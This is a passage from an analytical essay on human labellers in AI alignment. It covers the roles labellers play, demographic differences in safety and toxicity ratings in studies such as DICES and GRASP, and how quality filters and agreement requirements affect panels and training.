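Self-consistency helps in the extension and factual roles, since someone whose answers change at random isn't applying any standard. But a panel that drops people for changing their minds is no longer representative. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter would also make the panel's verdicts stricter.

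Writing skill fits none of the roles well. It is most plausible as expertise on questions about the writing itself, such as whether a letter is clear or a joke works. Good writers may also read guidelines carefully, which would help with extension, but a test of agreement measures that more directly. Selecting for writing skill rules out the authority role, because a panel of good writers is not a sample of the public. Anthropic's conjecture therefore depends on writing skill being evidence of good judgement.

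### Coyne's reading of the published projects

Coyne classifies OpenAI's two summarisation projects and InstructGPT as extension. The InstructGPT paper states that the model was aligned to its researchers' preferences. By the same criteria, the Llama 2 and BeaverTails tests also count as extension. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, because the researchers let workers interpret the terms themselves and chose them by their conversations, which he reads as showing that they were qualified to judge. He also classifies as evidence a 2022 DeepMind project that asked labellers whether answers broke particular rules.

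His examples of authority are methods for using labels. Jury learning, from 2022, models each labeller separately and lets the system's operator decide which groups count and in what proportions. A 2024 method gives priority during training to the groups the model serves worst.

Coyne also finds inconsistencies within projects. OpenAI asked InstructGPT candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which treats them as a source of independent knowledge, but also scored them on how well they matched the researchers. It told labellers to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, as some labellers follow what they take to be company policy and others follow their own views. He thinks the most serious fault is for a developer to claim that labellers decided independently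 while keeping control over them, because this makes the developer seem less responsible for any harm.

Some of these classifications are open to dispute. The DeepMind project's rules included one against offering financial advice. Applying a rule the developer wrote looks like extension, and Coyne treats a question about company policy as a sign of extension. Anthropic's researchers judged the result by agreement with themselves and by comparisons they had written, which suits extension better than evidence. In jury learning, whoever runs the system chooses the jury, so the method meets neither of Coyne's conditions for authority unless that person gives up the choice.

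Another objection is that labellers can't have authority over a company that hires, instructs and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then accept their decisions. The comparison holds only if a developer commits beforehand to accepting the labellers' decisions, and none of the training projects described so far reports doing so.

Deciding who assigns the roles is harder. Coyne recommends dividing labelling into separate questions, each with its own labellers and checks. He would leave an assistant's tone to the developer, a medication dose to the evidence role, and offensiveness to a measure of community standards. He would have representatives of the public decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election because, although the question has a factual answer, refusing to answer it is a political choice. A critic could say that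 this puts a fact to a vote. Someone must also decide how much weight each result gets when the results conflict, as they do over the fasting plan. Coyne replies that his three roles apply to that decision too, which is consistent but doesn't settle who should make it.

### Background and safety judgements

If representativeness is a selection criterion, it matters how much people's backgrounds change their labels. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety data that Fleisig and colleagues later used to test spammer filters. The 123 raters, all in the United States and balanced by age group and ethnicity, each judged the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a rater who answered yes to any question was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.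 The researchers removed 19 suspected spammers, leaving 104 raters.

The company's trust-and-safety staff had labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The staff alone considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and the crowd alone did in 4%. A rater who always voted with the majority would have matched the staff 66% of the time and failed a test with InstructGPT's 75% cutoff. Aroyo and colleagues describe the staff as experts, but the staff also write the raters' guidelines, so matching them is closer to extension than to factual evidence.

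Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these data. A person tells the chatbot that they should look for the lynching tree, and it replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so the majority verdict would depend on whom the project had hired. Because the groups are small, the 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, so most gaps are presumably narrower.

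Single traits often explain little. According to Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, the earlier analysis found no substantial differences in safety labels by ethnicity alone or gender alone, but did find them between combinations of the two. *GRASP* offers a way to test whether a group really judges differently:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

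A value near 1 means that people agree with their own group about as much as with outsiders. If people in a group agree with each other at 0.30 and with outsiders at 0.24, the value is 0.30/0.24, or 1.25. To see whether chance could produce this, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and count how often a random group's value is at least as high. A project could run this test on a pilot before deciding which traits to recruit by. It can't recruit by all of them, because two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups make 30 combinations, and a pool of 104 would put only three or four people in each.

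Quality filters can upset the balance that recruitment achieves. The 19 people removed from DICES included 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The researchers looked mainly for raters who worked too fast or always gave the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged those who disagreed unusually often, then checked their answers by hand. The removals may all have been right, but they left 57 women and 47 men.

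Gender made a difference in a larger and more recent study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related questions. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives 27% more than liberals. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and presumably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the rating itself. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings.

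Agreement on toxicity was low within each group (alpha of 0.33 to 0.44), so a person's gender or politics is a poor guide to how they will label an answer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios that were not about safety, and their choices were similar across demographic groups.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on White or liberal participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings. The differences were 3 to 5 percentage points. They don't show whose ratings were better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's judgement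 more closely than another's.

The same study tested how requiring raters to agree affects training. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, a majority vote by 0.158, and only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was small, which may explain much of its weaker result. Averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, so keeping some information about the disagreement probably helped too.

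Current projects still ask raters both to provide evidence of community standards and to apply written ones. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries and languages, uses three bilingual raters with lived experience of the place in question, which suits the first role. It also tells them to consult written standards whenever a case is borderline. If those standards record what local people think, the two roles are compatible. Otherwise, the written standards override the raters' local knowledge in the borderline cases, where it would have mattered most.
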